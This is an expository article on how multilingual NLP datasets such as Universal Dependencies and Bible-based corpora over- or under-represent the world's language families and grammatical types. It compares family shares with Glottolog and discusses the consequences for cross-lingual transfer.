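# Language-family and typological skew in multilingual NLP data, and its effect on transfer to low-resource languages

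## Language families, grammatical features and the databases that record them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in applications such as translation, search, speech recognition and chatbots. Multilingual NLP tries to handle many languages at once. Researchers train and test their systems on text that comes mostly from a few language families, above all Indo-European, which includes English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi. The languages in these datasets also tend to have similar grammar. A dataset is skewed when its mix of language families or grammatical features differs from that of the world's languages. Skew affects how far one can trust a system's reported scores and how well the system works for speakers of rarer languages.

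Measuring skew in a multilingual dataset requires a list of the world's languages sorted into families and a record of how their grammars differ. Linguists have compiled both, but neither is complete, and the gaps are unevenly distributed.

### Families, genera and isolates

A language family is a group of languages descended from one common ancestor. French, Spanish and Romanian descend from Latin, which is well documented in writing. Latin, Old Norse and Sanskrit share an older ancestor that was never written down, so linguists infer it from regular correspondences between the sounds of words in its descendants. A language with no demonstrable relatives, such as Basque, is called an isolate.

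Language families vary greatly in age, which makes them awkward units to count. Typologists, who compare the structures of languages, therefore also use a smaller unit, the genus. The *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS) defines a genus as a group no more than 3,500 or 4,000 years old whose languages are fairly obviously related, even without detailed comparison. Germanic, Slavic and Celtic are genera within Indo-European. A genus in New Guinea is meant to be roughly comparable to one in Europe, though WALS calls its choices of genera "educated guesses".

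The usual list of languages is Glottolog, a free online catalogue from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. *Glottolog 5.3* (Hammarström, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) gives every language, dialect and family a permanent code and links it to a bibliography of 460,382 grammars, dictionaries, word lists and similar works.

According to Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026), the editors list a language only if they have convincing evidence that it is not mutually intelligible with any other. For the language of the Flecheiros, an uncontacted group in western Brazil, that evidence came from a single meeting, where speakers of Kanamari, the language most likely to be related, could not understand them. To place a language in a family, the editors also need at least 50 or so items of basic vocabulary. Gamela, an extinct language of northeastern Brazil, is unclassifiable because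 only 19 of its words survive. The editors assign two languages to the same family only if their similarities are greater than chance would produce and inheritance explains them better than borrowing does.

On 2 March 2026 these rules gave Glottolog 7,674 spoken first languages, in 246 families and 183 isolates. It lists sign languages (227 of them), pidgins and a few other kinds separately. The largest families in version 5.3 are these:

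| Family | Main region | Languages | Share of 7,674 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic-Congo | Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,408 | 18% |
| Austronesian | Island Southeast Asia, the Pacific, Madagascar | 1,276 | 17% |
| Indo-European | Europe, South Asia | 586 | 8% |
| Sino-Tibetan | East Asia, the Himalayas | 519 | 7% |
| Afro-Asiatic | North Africa, the Middle East | 381 | 5% |
| Nuclear Trans New Guinea | New Guinea | 317 | 4% |
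| Pama-Nyungan | Australia | 250 | 3% |

Indo-European ranks third among language families by number of languages and first by number of speakers. It is one of 429 families if each isolate counts as a family. A dataset's skew can therefore look bad or tolerable depending on whether one counts languages, speakers or families. *A quantitative and typological study of Early Slavic participle clauses* (2024) compared one multilingual dataset with Glottolog and found that the dataset lacked about 48% of the world's families. Most of the missing families had fewer than ten languages.

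The number of language families is disputed. Ethnologue's *What are the largest language families?* gives 142, with two-thirds of all languages in the six largest. Ethnologue is a commercial catalogue from SIL International, an organisation with missionary roots. In *How Many Language Families are there in the World?*, Campbell counted 406, including isolates, and warned that no count can be definitive.

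Much of the disagreement is about how much proof a large grouping needs, as with Niger-Congo in Africa. Niger-Congo is Ethnologue's largest family, but Glottolog instead has the smaller Atlantic-Congo, whose core is supported by regular sound correspondences and shared systems of noun classes and verb endings. According to Glottolog's *Family* page for Atlantic-Congo, nobody has yet shown that Mande, Kordofanian, Ijoid, Kru or Dogon meet those criteria, so the editors leave them out. WALS generally follows the 2000 edition of Ethnologue and uses Niger-Congo, although in New Guinea it splits families much more finely than Ethnologue did.

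The number of language families in a dataset depends on the catalogue used to classify its languages. Glottolog places Yoruba and Bambara in separate families, Atlantic-Congo and Mande, while Ethnologue places both in one family. A dataset's share of the world's language families is therefore meaningful only if both counts come from the same catalogue.

### Two grammatical features

A typological feature is a structural property that differs between languages, and each form it can take is a feature value. WALS maps "only structural features" because these, unlike particular words and sounds, can be compared across unrelated languages.

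The best-known feature is the order of subject, object and verb. Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* classifies 1,376 languages by the order they use in plain statements where both subject and object contain a noun, as in "The dog chased the cat".

| Dominant order | Example | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object–verb (SOV) | Japanese | 564 | 41% |
| Subject–verb–object (SVO) | English, Mandarin | 488 | 35% |
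| Verb–subject–object (VSO) | Irish | 95 | 7% |
| Verb–object–subject (VOS) | Nias (Indonesia) | 25 | 2% |
| Object–verb–subject (OVS) | Hixkaryana (Brazil) | 11 | 1% |
| Object–subject–verb (OSV) | Nadëb (Brazil) | 4 | 0.3% |
| No dominant order | German | 189 | 14% |

Verb-last order predominates across most of Asia, in New Guinea, and in North America outside the Pacific Northwest and Mesoamerica. Subject-verb-object (SVO) order predominates in only three areas: much of sub-Saharan Africa, a zone from China south through Indonesia into the western Pacific, and Europe and the Mediterranean. A dataset that overrepresents European languages will therefore tend to overrepresent SVO order.

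A single word-order value per language leaves out variation within the language. Russian allows every order of subject, verb and object, but Dryer records it as SVO because that order is dominant. German puts the verb in the middle of a simple main clause and at the end of a subordinate one, and he records it as having no dominant order. He also notes that clauses where the subject and object are both full nouns are not especially frequent in speech, since at least one is usually a pronoun, and he considers the simpler contrast between object–verb and verb–object languages more useful.

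The second feature is whether a language mainly adds its grammatical affixes to the end of a word (suffixing) or the beginning (prefixing). A Turkish sentence in Dryer's *Order of Object and Verb* shows both features. In *Mehmed-i gör-dü-m*, "I saw Mehmet", the object comes before the verb, and the verb *gör*, "see", takes the suffixes *-dü* for past tense and *-m* for "I". In Nias, by contrast, the subject marker comes before the verb, as with *i-* in *i-rino*, "she cooked". WALS places languages on a scale from strongly suffixing to strongly prefixing, with a separate value for those that have few affixes of either kind. Suffixing is much more common worldwide.

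Some grammatical features tend to occur together. *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the use of typology in NLP, gives the example that languages with prepositions usually put a possessor after the noun ("the house of the man"), while languages with postpositions usually put it before. Norwegian is an exception. Because of these tendencies, a dataset that overrepresents one word order will probably overrepresent several other features as well.

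Related languages inherit features from their common ancestor, and neighbouring languages borrow features from each other. Albanian, Bulgarian and Romanian belong to different branches of Indo-European, yet all three put the definite article after the noun because their speakers have lived side by side. A language's family therefore gives some indication of its grammar, but not a reliable one.

### WALS, Grambank and URIEL

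WALS is the oldest of the three large sources of feature values that NLP researchers use. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned the whole atlas into a quiz for language models. They counted 192 features, 2,660 languages and 76,475 recorded values. If every feature were recorded for every language, there would be 510,720 values, so the atlas is about 15% complete.

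An entry is simply a list of features with a value for each. This is a small part of the one for English, which WALS places in the genus Germanic and the family Indo-European:

| Feature | Value for English |
|---|---|
| 26A Prefixing vs. suffixing in inflection | Strongly suffixing |
| 33A Coding of nominal plurality | Plural suffix |
| 81A Order of subject, object and verb | SVO |
| 83A Order of object and verb | Verb–object |
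| 87A Order of adjective and noun | Adjective–noun |

The newer Grambank (2023) covers 2,467 language varieties and 195 features. Its coders answered the same questionnaire for every language and filled a far larger share of their table than the WALS contributors did. Most questions are yes-or-no. WALS has one word-order feature with seven values, while Grambank has separate questions on whether a normal order puts the verb first, in the middle or last, so a language with two common orders can get two yeses.

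Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built URIEL in 2017 for use in NLP. They merged WALS with several other databases and converted the values into strings of ones and zeros, called vectors, which the program lang2vec retrieves. The vectors for two languages can be used to calculate their typological distance, a single number for how much their recorded feature values differ.

Calculations of this kind work poorly when values are missing, so URIEL also offers vectors with the gaps filled in. An algorithm predicts each missing value from the nearest languages, judged by family tree, geography and known features. For example, if no one has recorded the word order of a language in New Guinea, and most of its neighbours put the verb last, the filled-in vector will probably record it as verb-final too. Such a guess is sensible and may well be right, but a distance between two thinly described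 languages then largely reflects their relatives and neighbours, and misses any unusual features that nobody has recorded. The problem is worst for isolates, which have no relatives to predict from.

### Where the databases are thin

Nobody can enter a feature value for a language without a description to take it from. Glottolog grades languages by the most extensive description available for each:

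| Most extensive description | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of more than 300 pages | 2,001 | 25% |
| Shorter grammar | 985 | 12% |
| Grammar sketch | 1,972 | 25% |
| Dictionary, text, phonology or study of one feature | 1,048 | 13% |
| Word list or less | 1,896 | 24% |

The grade is generous because a language with one grammar scores the same as a language with fifty. Even so, about a quarter of the world's languages have nothing beyond a word list, and for most purposes they cannot be included in a grammatical database. As a result, samples favour languages that somebody has written about, which typologists call bibliographic bias. In 2011 the founders of Glottolog presented its bibliography as a way to counter this bias.

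The bias also affects the languages that are included. Arčon and colleagues found that WALS records between 95 and 159 features for each language in its core sample of 100, which its editors chose for diversity of family and region. Going by the totals, the other 2,560 or so languages average about 25 features each. There may therefore be hardly any features on which to compare two obscure languages, whereas two well-described ones can differ on a hundred.

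Some cells in WALS are empty because the feature does not apply to the language, not because data is missing. For instance, a supplementary map for languages that alternate between two word orders covers 67 languages because it is not relevant to the rest. The figure of 15% therefore makes the atlas look somewhat emptier than it is.

The more serious problem is that the baseline may also be skewed. Researchers who compare the word orders in a dataset with those of "the world's languages" usually take the world figures from Dryer's sample of 1,376 languages, about 18% of those in Glottolog. The sample is large and geographically broad, but it includes only described languages. If the undescribed ones are mostly in regions where verb-final order is common, the true share of SOV languages is higher than 41%, and datasets full of SVO languages are less representative than they appear.

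### Choosing a sample of languages

No one can study all 7,674 languages, so every study and dataset is a sample. Statisticians distinguish the population, everything they want to draw conclusions about, from the sampling frame, the list they actually pick from. For languages, the two are rarely the same. A typologist studying grammar can pick only from languages with an adequate description. Glottolog's list includes 975 languages it rates as extinct, 12% of those with an endangerment rating. A historian of language wants extinct languages in the frame, but a company building a translation app presumably does not.

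In a random sample, every language in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. A random sample of 100 Glottolog languages would contain, on average, 18 Atlantic-Congo languages, 17 Austronesian, seven or eight Indo-European and two isolates. Such a sample represents the catalogue fairly but is less useful for testing whether two features tend to occur together. The 18 Atlantic-Congo languages may share features because they inherited the same grammar, so they are not 18 independent pieces of evidence.

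Typologists call a sample designed for that job, or for estimating how likely a feature value is, a probability sample. They keep its languages as independent of each other as they can, for example by taking at most one from each genus and spreading them across continents.

A variety sample instead aims to include as many different feature values as possible, including rare ones. Random selection does this badly. Only four of Dryer's 1,376 languages have object–subject–verb order, and a random sample of 100 would miss all four about three times in four. Anyone testing whether a parser can handle every existing word order therefore has to include such a language deliberately. The core sample in WALS is close to a variety sample.

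The last type is the convenience sample, a set of languages chosen because data for them already exists. Most multilingual NLP datasets are convenience samples, which is acceptable because the alternative is often no dataset. But an average over a convenience sample describes only the languages in it, and extending it to the world's languages requires further argument that the rest behave similarly.

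### Labels, text and transfer

Modern language systems learn from two kinds of data, and a language may have plenty of one and little of the other. Labelled data is text that people have marked with the answers a system should learn to give, such as the part of speech of each word, the names of people and places, or the grammatical structure of the sentence. Labelling takes skill and a good deal of time, and Ponti and colleagues note that most of the world's languages have almost no labelled data. Pretraining text is unlabelled writing, mostly from the web, that a large model learns from in the first stage of its training. It costs much less per word, but people must already have written it. According to the 2016 figures that Ponti and colleagues cite, about a third of the world's languages are in vigorous use but have no developed writing system.

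A low-resource language is one with little digital text and little or no labelled data. It may still have many millions of speakers.

The standard remedy is cross-lingual transfer, which uses what a model learned from one language (the source) to perform a task in another (the target). In the simplest version, a researcher trains a parser on labelled Spanish, for example, and then runs it on Galician. Older methods transfer the labels, either by matching the words of a text to those of its translation or by translating the sentences automatically. Transfer is zero-shot if the model gets no labelled examples in the target language. A model pretrained on a large amount of Galician text can still count as zero-shot on Galician parsing, so two zero-shot scores can reflect very different amounts of exposure to the target language.

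Transfer is hard partly because source and target languages order their words differently. Typological databases should help, for instance in choosing a source language whose grammar resembles the target's. In the work up to 2018 that Ponti and colleagues surveyed, typological information brought consistent but modest improvements. They attributed the modest size of the gains partly to NLP researchers using too few of the available features, and partly to the databases' patchy coverage and coarse categories.

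## Universal Dependencies compared with the world's language families

A treebank is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure annotators have marked word by word. Treebanks are among the most laborious kinds of labelled data to make. The largest multilingual set is Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project with over 600 contributors by its own count. Researchers use it to train and test parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence, and linguists use it to compare languages. UD publishes the family of each of its languages, so anyone can measure how far its mix of families differs from the world's.

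### What the annotation contains

UD gives the dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical features of each word, and links the words of a sentence into a tree. For "The dog chased the cat", the annotation amounts to this:

| Word | Dictionary form | Part of speech | Features | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | the | determiner | definite | dog | determiner |
| dog | dog | noun | singular | chased | subject |
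| chased | chase | verb | past tense | – | root |
| the | the | determiner | definite | cat | determiner |
| cat | cat | noun | singular | chased | object |

In Universal Dependencies (UD), every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, and a label names the relation between them. UD uses the same 17 part-of-speech tags and the same core list of relations for all languages. The subject of a Finnish verb therefore carries the same label as the subject of a Hindi verb, so a researcher can train a parser on Finnish and score it on Hindi without converting the annotations.

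Some of the annotation in Universal Dependencies is automatic. Many treebanks were converted automatically from older ones, then corrected by hand to varying degrees. One of the three Galician treebanks was produced by automatic parsing, and the larger of the two Haitian Creole treebanks was annotated by a program.

### From 10 languages to 193

The project publishes a new release about every six months. These figures come from Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*:

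| Release | Date | Treebanks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.4 | November 2016 | 64 | 47 |
| 2.3 | November 2018 | 129 | 76 |
| 2.7 | November 2020 | 183 | 104 |
| 2.11 | November 2022 | 243 | 138 |
| 2.15 | November 2024 | 296 | 168 |
| 2.17 | November 2025 | 339 | 186 |

Release 2.18 followed on 15 May 2026, with 2.3 million sentences and 38.2 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). By late November 2026, some of the project's pages linked to a release 2.19, but the front page still listed 2.18 as the latest. The counts below are for 2.18.

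### The count by family

Universal Dependencies' *Languages* gives the family and genus of 284 languages, of which 193 have a treebank in release 2.18. Glottolog's 7,674 spoken first languages include counterparts for 185 of the 193. The other eight are Esperanto, two sign languages, and five mixtures, such as the Turkish and German that bilingual speakers combine in one conversation.

Dividing a family's share of UD languages by its share of Glottolog languages shows how over- or under-represented it is in UD. A ratio of 1 means its representation is proportional. Indo-European has 87 of UD's 185 languages (47.0%) and 586 of Glottolog's 7,674 (7.6%), so its ratio is 6.2. Glottolog shares marked "about" are rounded.

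| Family | Languages in UD 2.18 | Share of UD | Share of Glottolog | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uralic | 13 | 7.0% | about 0.6% | about 11 |
| Turkic | 10 | 5.4% | about 0.6% | about 9 |
| Tupian | 11 | 5.9% | about 0.9% | about 6.5 |
| Indo-European | 87 | 47.0% | 7.6% | 6.2 |
| Dravidian | 4 | 2.2% | about 1% | about 2 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 13 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 1.4 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 6 | 3.2% | 6.8% | 0.5 |
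| Pama-Nyungan | 1 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.17 |
| Austronesian | 5 | 2.7% | 16.6% | 0.16 |
| Atlantic-Congo | 5 | 2.7% | 18.3% | 0.15 |
| Nuclear Trans New Guinea | 0 | 0% | 4.1% | 0 |

The other 30 languages are two creoles and 28 languages from 22 smaller families and isolates.

A proportional sample of 185 languages would include about 14 Indo-European, 31 Austronesian and 34 Atlantic-Congo languages. About one in seven Indo-European languages has a treebank, compared with one in 280 Atlantic-Congo languages. UD has 16 Germanic languages, as many as it has from Austronesian, Atlantic-Congo and Sino-Tibetan combined, though those three families make up 42% of the world's languages.

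Uralic, which includes Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, is even more over-represented by this ratio than Indo-European, and so is Turkic. The skew is therefore at least partly geographical. UD over-represents the languages of Europe and the countries around it, whichever family they belong to.

Tupian, a family of lowland South America, has a high ratio because of a single project, TuDeT, which produced nine of the 11 Tupian treebanks. Without those nine, the ratio would be close to 1. Fabrício Ferraz Gerardi, who worked on several of them, also annotated the treebanks for Bororo and Xavante, two Brazilian languages from other families. A small team can evidently change a small family's position in the table within a few years, though nobody has yet done this for the families of New Guinea.

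The next release will probably show the same effect. In November 2026, the front page described treebanks for 33 languages that are not in release 2.18. Fifteen of these are Mongolic or Tungusic, and one project, GDUD, took example sentences from reference grammars for 14 of them. Eight are Indo-European, one is Austronesian (Tagabawa, from the Philippines) and none is Atlantic-Congo. Adding all 33 would lower the Indo-European share from 47% to 44%, but the Austronesian share would stay below 3%.

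Ratios for very small families mean little. Basque, an isolate, has a ratio of 41 because it is one of 185 languages in UD and one of 7,674 in Glottolog. If it had no treebank, its ratio would be zero.

### Treebanks and words

The table above counts each language once, so Portuguese, with seven treebanks, counts the same as Tswana, a southern African language with 50 annotated sentences. Counting treebanks instead of languages raises the Indo-European share to 55%, or 193 of the 353 treebanks in release 2.18. English has 13 treebanks, as many as the Austronesian and Atlantic-Congo families combined.

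Stricter data requirements raise the Indo-European share further. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (2026) examined how much a grammatical measurement varies between two treebanks of the same language, so it needed languages with at least two treebanks from independent sources. Of the 38 languages that qualified, 24 (63%) were Indo-European.

The imbalance in words is probably greater still, because the biggest treebanks belong to languages with long-established research groups. One German treebank, HDT, has about 3.4 million words, or 9% of UD. The treebank for Ruuli, a Bantu language of Uganda, has about 8,000. Even if UD's treebanks for Gbaya, Wolof and Yoruba averaged 100,000 words each, which is a generous estimate, Atlantic-Congo would have 0.8% of UD's words, and its ratio would be about 0.04 instead of 0.15.

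The project's own descriptions show how widely sizes vary:

| Treebank | Family | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese CINTIL | Indo-European | 476,000 tokens |
| Estonian EDT | Uralic | 437,769 tokens |
| Basque BDT | Isolate | 121,443 tokens |
| Khoekhoe KDT | Khoe-Kwadi | 27,000 tokens |
| Javanese CSUI | Austronesian | 14,000 words |
| Naga Suansu | Sino-Tibetan | 3,100 tokens |
| Nenets Tundra | Uralic | 1,272 tokens |
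| Tswana Popapolelo | Atlantic-Congo | 50 sentences |

The Nenets treebank comes from about 11 minutes of recorded speech by one person, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Nenets Tundra*.

At least six languages in release 2.18 have 150 sentences or fewer in total: Azerbaijani, Latgalian, Luxembourgish, Old English, South Levantine Arabic and Tswana. The Latgalian, Luxembourgish and Old English treebanks are just translations of the Cairo sentences, a standard set of 20 that contributors use to illustrate the annotation. All six languages have too little data to train a parser from scratch. Three of them are Indo-European, so tiny treebanks inflate that family's count too. *A Data-free Universal Prior over Syntactic Structures* (2026) reports 34,134 valid trees for Spanish but only 807 for Breton, 349 for Bhojpuri and 100 for Sinhala, all of which are Indo-European.

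Small treebanks are still useful for testing parsers trained on other languages, and contributors often reserve them for that. All 536 sentences of one Tamil treebank are test data. But the scores can be very imprecise. The treebank for Suansu, an endangered language of the border between India and Myanmar, has 2,945 tokens for training and 157 for testing. If a parser gets 70% of the 157 right, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, even on the optimistic assumption that its errors are independent. Researchers could tell which of two parsers was better at Suansu only if their scores differed a great deal.

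### Does the result depend on how one counts?

Of the 185 languages in UD, 26 are dead or are older stages of living languages. Sixteen of these are Indo-European, including Latin, Gothic, Hittite and Old Irish. The other ten, which include Akkadian and Coptic, belong to other families. Leaving out all 26 reduces the Indo-European share only from 47% to 45%.

UD also divides some languages finely. It counts Croatian and Serbian as two languages, although their speakers understand each other, and Armenian as four (Eastern, Western, Middle and Classical). Counting genera removes most of this effect. Apart from the creoles, the 185 languages belong to 66 genera, and 12 of these (18%) are Indo-European, far below the 47% Indo-European share of languages. Much of the Indo-European excess therefore comes from repeated coverage of a few genera. Germanic, Slavic, Romance and Indic account for 59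 of the 87 Indo-European languages. Even so, 18% is a large share, since WALS has more than 500 genera worldwide and only a dozen or so are Indo-European.

Disagreements about which languages belong to which family matter less. UD takes its families mostly from WALS but lists Mande separately, so its five Niger-Congo languages all belong to Glottolog's Atlantic-Congo. If UD followed Ethnologue and put Bambara, a Mande language, in Niger-Congo, the count would rise from five to six. Counting Haitian Creole with French, and Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) with English, would raise Indo-European from 87 to 89. Trans-New Guinea would stay at zero under any reclassification, because UD 2.18 has no language native to New Guinea.

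Counting speakers makes a much larger difference. Over 40% of the world's people have an Indo-European first language, so UD's 47% Indo-European share is close to proportional on that measure. This is a reasonable defence of UD as a resource for building software. It does not help a researcher who wants to know whether a parser can handle the range of human grammar, because that range includes patterns used by few speakers.

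Contributors to UD could also reply that they never promised a proportional sample. According to Zeman, the project aims to make multilingual parsers easier to build, help systems learn across languages, and support parsing research that takes typology into account. UD is a convenience sample because anyone with a suitable corpus who is willing to do the work can add a language, and it would be unfair to blame the organisers for treebanks that nobody has offered them. Still, typological comparison requires a varied sample, though not a proportional one, and UD covers 32 of the 429 families and isolates in Glottolog.

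The larger problem is that UD's gaps can carry over into work that builds on it. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which tests whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, draws on UD 2.15 and has many of the same gaps. *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) uses 33 UD languages to trace how a language model learns syntax. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) takes word-order frequencies for "languages of the world" from UD 2.17, though it also uses translations of the New Testament, which exist in many more languages. Such studies need to correct for family, or at least report results family by family, because nearly half of the languages in an average over UD are Indo-European.

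### Does one scheme fit every grammar?

Adding more Austronesian languages to UD would also test the annotation scheme, which has to decide what counts as a subject. In English this is usually easy. In many languages of the Philippines it is not, as two Tagalog sentences show:

- *Bumili ang babae ng isda*: "The woman bought fish."
- *Binili ng babae ang isda*: "The woman bought the fish."

The word *ang* marks the more prominent participant, and the form of the verb shows whether that is the buyer or the thing bought. The woman is a full participant in both sentences, and neither sentence is clearly more basic than the other, a pattern linguists call symmetrical voice. The second sentence slightly resembles the English passive "The fish was bought by the woman", but the English passive demotes the woman to an optional phrase.

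An annotator has at least three ways to label the second sentence. If the subject is whatever follows *ang*, the fish is the subject and the woman is the object, so the order is verb–object–subject. If the subject is whoever acts, the woman is the subject and the order is verb–subject–object. If the sentence is a passive, it has no object and is left out of any count of subject, object and verb order. A linguist who calculates Tagalog's word order from a treebank will partly be measuring the annotator's decision.

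UD does allow for some differences between languages. Its list of voices includes some for Philippine languages, such as "location focus", and contributors may divide the standard relations into subtypes for their own language. The Nenets team added a layer of labels for topics, because a Nenets verb can agree with its object when the object is what the sentence is about. *Crosslingual Dependency Parsing of Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori using Universal Dependencies* (Gilbert, Coto-Solano and colleagues, 2025) presents the first UD treebank of Hawaiian, which is Austronesian like the Philippine languages, and describes some difficulties in fitting its grammar to the scheme.

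This flexibility makes treebanks harder to compare. *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for African languages in a variant of the UD scheme, uses 69 relation labels for isiXhosa and 29 for Wolof, although the Wolof treebank is more than twice as large. One label, for dependents whose exact role the annotators leave unspecified, occurs 187 times per thousand tokens in Swahili and never in Yoruba. Some of this variation must reflect real grammatical differences, but a parser trained on one of these treebanks would score lower on another simply because it had learned different annotation conventions.

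UD is still usable for Austronesian languages. Its designers describe the scheme as a balance between several aims, including support for tasks such as machine translation, and a label can be useful for translation even if linguists dispute it. But the collection includes only five Austronesian languages, so the people most likely to object to its definition of a subject have had little data to support their arguments.

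### Other hand-annotated corpora

Corpora with simpler labels show that the skew is avoidable. The best example is MasakhaNER, in which African researchers and speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its second version (2022) covers 20 African languages. Sixteen of these are Atlantic-Congo, more than three times as many as in UD. Marking names takes less training than drawing syntactic trees, but the main difference is that the Masakhane research community set out to cover African languages instead of waiting for existing corpora.

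Universal NER, which also labels names, started from UD texts. Its first release (2024) had 13 languages, ten of them Indo-European and none Atlantic-Congo. Austronesian came close to its proportional share, but in a set this small that took only two languages, Tagalog and Cebuano. PARSEME marks verb-based expressions, such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning is not the sum of their parts. Version 1.3 (2023) covers 26 languages, 19 of them Indo-European and none Austronesian or Atlantic-Congo. That is more skewed than UD, perhaps because spotting idioms takes annotators who know the language very well, and because the project grew out of a European research network.

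Unlike UD, UniMorph consists of tables of word forms, such as "chase, chased, chasing", with the grammatical features of each form. It covers about 180 languages. Much of the data comes from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, so a language can have a large table without anyone annotating a sentence. The tables show how a language builds its words but not how it orders them, so UniMorph cannot fill UD's gaps in syntax.

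### Datasets that the catalogues miss

All these counts cover only data registered in a known place. A May 2026 study compared catalogued and uncatalogued datasets for 200 widely spoken languages. For 118 of them (59%), it found nothing in two of the main catalogues. A researcher who relied on those catalogues would conclude that these 118 languages had no data, although some may have datasets on a university website or in the appendix of a paper.

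UD also omits some existing treebanks. Its list of 284 languages does not include Hawaiian, although Gilbert and colleagues made a Hawaiian treebank. *AfriSUD* covers at least four Atlantic-Congo languages that have no treebank in UD 2.18: isiXhosa, Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Efik. Adding these would bring the family to nine languages and raise its ratio from 0.15 to about 0.26. A proportional share would be about 34 languages, so UD would have to be missing dozens of Atlantic-Congo treebanks for the family to reach it. That seems unlikely, because treebanks take a lot of work and their makers are usually keen to publish them. For data that takes less work to produce, such as word lists or recordings, a zero in a catalogue is much weaker evidence that none exists.

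## Bible translations and glossed sentences: many languages, few kinds of text

Universal Dependencies has few Atlantic-Congo and Austronesian languages partly because treebanks require trained annotators. Missionaries have translated the Bible all over the world without them. In August 2025, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament and 776 a complete Old Testament, according to a count cited in *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026). Corpora made from these translations have a mix of language families much closer to the world's.

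A parallel corpus contains the same text in several languages, matched passage by passage. Translators keep the Bible's chapter and verse numbers, so matching verses is trivial even in a language nobody on the project can read. The standard collection is the Parallel Bible Corpus, first published in 2014.

### Family shares in a Bible corpus

The dataset mentioned earlier, which lacked about 48% of the world's families, came from this collection. *A quantitative and typological study of Early Slavic participle clauses* selected the 1,444 languages that had a New Testament and compared their families with Glottolog's. The Glottolog shares below differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from an older version and include sign languages. The ratio has the same meaning as before.

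| Family | Languages in corpus | Share of corpus | Share of Glottolog | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic-Congo | 249 | 17.2% | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| Austronesian | 246 | 17.0% | 16.9% | 1.0 |
| Indo-European | 110 | 7.6% | 7.8% | 1.0 |
| Nuclear Trans New Guinea | 94 | 6.5% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 90 | 6.2% | 5.8% | 1.1 |
| Otomanguean | 79 | 5.5% | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 47 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 0.7 |
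| Mayan | 25 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 3.8 |
| Pama-Nyungan | 13 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.3 |
| Austroasiatic | 10 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| Tai-Kadai | 3 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Sign languages | 0 | 0% | 2.1% | 0 |

The three largest families have almost exactly their proportional shares. Indo-European, whose ratio in Universal Dependencies is 6.2, is no longer over-represented at all.

The match is worse further down the table. The corpus has 25 of Glottolog's 35 Mayan languages but only 13 of its 268 Pama-Nyungan ones. The Americas and Africa each account for 23% of the corpus, though the Americas have 15% of the world's languages and Africa has 29%. The history of missionary work probably explains much of this. Many Australian languages lost their last speakers before anyone translated a New Testament into them. But *ParCourE* (2021), which presents a search tool for the Parallel Bible Corpus, warns that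 nobody knows how the corpus's languages were selected.

The corpus represents the big families in accurate proportions but has large gaps elsewhere. It includes 121 of 233 families and only 16 of 167 isolates. If each isolate counts as a family, the corpus covers 34% of all families, compared with 7% for Universal Dependencies. The missing families together contain fewer than one in ten of the world's languages, so the gaps matter mainly to researchers who need a variety sample.

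### Copying labels from English

Hardly any of these languages has an annotated corpus. Researchers can produce one automatically by annotation projection, which copies labels from a language that has them to the corresponding words in a translation. The largest result is a corpus of 1,942 languages, about a quarter of the world's, with a part-of-speech tag on many of the words. *The taggedPBC* (2025) describes how its author made it:

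1. Select verses that should be easy to match. The author kept those in which two modern English translations share at least four dictionary words, and which contain a verb found in at least five other verses. This left 1,884.
2. Convert all scripts to Latin letters, and train a program for each language to split words into recurring pieces, which should roughly correspond to stems and affixes.
3. Train a statistical model for each language to link its words to English ones. The model has no dictionary. It treats two words as likely translations if they keep appearing in the same verses.
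4. Tag the English verses with an existing program.
5. Use the model to translate each word into English. If the resulting word is in the English verse, copy its tag. Otherwise leave the word untagged.

A verse from Matthew shows how this would work. It is in Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole of Guinea-Bissau, and appears in a paper by Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. *E ka ta sumia* means "they do not sow":

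| Kiriol word | English match | Tag copied |
|---|---|---|
| e | they | pronoun |
| ka | not | particle |
| ta | none, or "do" | none, or auxiliary |
| sumia | sow | verb |

The word *ta* marks habitual action, and the English translation has no separate word for this. So *ta* gets either no tag or the tag of whichever English word the model linked it to.

Cases like *ta* are common. In most of the 1,942 languages, more than half of the words have no tag. Some word classes are missing entirely because the tags are copied from English, which lacks those classes. One example is the Mandarin classifier, which is required between a number and a noun, as in *sān běn shū*, "three books", where *běn* is the classifier for books.

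The links between words can also be wrong. In the Early Slavic study, the author checked how well two alignment programs found the counterpart of English "when". The better one was right 96.5% of the time in Norwegian, 90% in Russian and 77.9% in Italian. The other was right only 59.3% of the time in Italian, because it tended to link "when" to an unrelated word if the translation had no equivalent.

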